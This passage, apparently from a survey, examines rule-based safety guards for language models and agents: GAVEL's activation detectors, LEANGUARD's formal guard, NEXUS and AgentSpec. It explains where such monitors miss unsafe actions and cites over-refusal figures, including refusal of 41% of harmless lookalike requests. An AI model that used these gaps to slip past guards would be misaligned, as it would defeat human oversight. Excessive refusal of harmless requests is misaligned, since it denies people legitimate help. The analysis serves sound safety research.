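Mistakes in the form make matters worse. Lyu and Rahmani compared the language model's entries with the majority view of six people on 200 requests. When asked whether a request sought step-by-step instructions, the model wrongly answered yes 43 times out of 182 and never wrongly answered no. Each such error can bring a harmless request under the rule above. On eight harmful requests, all about self-harm, the model replied with a refusal or words of support instead of filling in the form.

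The rules are used only during training. The trained model refused 85% of toxic requests and 41% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. Someone who audited the rules would know exactly which answers the training rewarded, but would still have to test the model to find out what it had learned.

### Readable rules on top of unreadable detectors

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, apply rules to the numbers inside a language model while it writes. Their rule against phishing, which means tricking people into giving away information or access, is easy to read:

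```
refuse if: creating content
       and (telling someone to click, or telling someone to grant access,
            or personal information)
```

The rules combine 23 such elements. A small neural network, trained on about 300 short texts for each element, estimates which elements are present from the model's internal numbers. The rule is readable, but what counts as "creating content" depends on that network. The Pong agents had the same problem, since what counted as the "ball" depended on their detector.

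*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes symbolic guards, which people can reason about formally, from guards that depend on a language model to write or run them. GAVEL has parts of both kinds. A solver could prove that two of GAVEL's rules never conflict, but it couldn't prove from the rules alone that GAVEL will stop a phishing message.

The detectors work fairly well on the test conversations, which a language model wrote. GAVEL caught 86% to 100% of cases in four kinds of misuse tested in English, with false alarms on at most 1% of harmless conversations about similar subjects. On more general conversations, the false alarm rate was 0.8% for one collection and 8.8% for another. When a rule applies, GAVEL shows which words activated each element, so a person can check the alarm, but there is no comparable record to check when it misses a case.

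The names of a rule's detectors may reveal little about what the rule flags. One rule applies whenever the model is creating content and the topic is electoral politics. That would seem to cover a school essay about an election, yet the rule flagged only 2% of the harmless conversations on related subjects. Perhaps few of those conversations asked for written content, or perhaps the detectors respond to something narrower than their names suggest, and readers can't tell which from the rule alone.

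The readable version of a rule can also differ from what the computer runs. Rozenfeld and colleagues also give the phishing rule as a formula. The readable version refers to an instruction to grant access, but the formula refers to an instruction to provide something, such as personal details. This is probably a slip, but a person who approved the readable version would have approved a different rule from the one in the formula.

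The elements' training texts work for any language model, but each model needs its own detectors. A developer who replaces the model could therefore keep every rule word for word while changing what the terms in those rules detect.

### Auditing the guard and auditing the agent

Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses at toy Pong, where the tree itself chose the actions. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model proposes an action, such as issuing a refund, and a separate program, the guard, lets it through only if a formal policy allows it. The paper proves a guarantee about the guard's decisions, but not about what the language model will propose.

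Such a guarantee is valuable because it doesn't depend on understanding the agent. If every pouring action goes through the guard and the guard identifies objects correctly, the robot will not pour water on anything missing from the list. This holds for any language model, including an untested one.

The guarantee covers only what the rules describe, however, and AutoSpec's rules don't describe everything unsafe. How much harm gets past them depends on the agent as well. If the agent attempts something unsafe in a share $u$ of its runs, and the guard has recall $r$, then the share of runs in which something unsafe gets through is

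$$u\,(1 - r).$$

With a recall of 0.917, the guard would miss about 8 unsafe attempts in a million runs if the agent makes one every 10,000 runs, and about 830 if it makes one every 100 runs. An audit of the guard would give the same result in both cases.

The recall can change too, because Ma and colleagues measured it on particular unsafe runs. A new model may attempt different things, and the same rules may catch more or fewer of them. Ma and colleagues give this as a reason to keep updating the rules, but an update can only use attempts that someone has already seen and labelled.

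A guard checks actions, but the same action can serve a good or a bad purpose. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) combine nine readable rules with a learned risk score. They tested this guard on pairs of harmful and harmless tasks that often involved the same tools, without showing it the users' requests. It flagged the harmless tasks almost as often as the harmful ones. The difference lay in the requests, so reading the nine rules more carefully would not have helped.

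In AgentSpec, a rule can stop an action, refer it to the user, replace it with a fixed action, or have the language model reconsider. The last option gives the decision back to the agent, so an auditor who reads such a rule knows when the model will have to reconsider, but not what it will do next.

A record of blocked actions gives some evidence about the agent. If the agent keeps trying to delete system files, the developer learns something about the model that reading the rules would not have revealed. But the record contains only the attempts that the rules block. It would be empty both for an agent that never tried anything unsafe and for one whose unsafe attempts all fell under "otherwise: allow".
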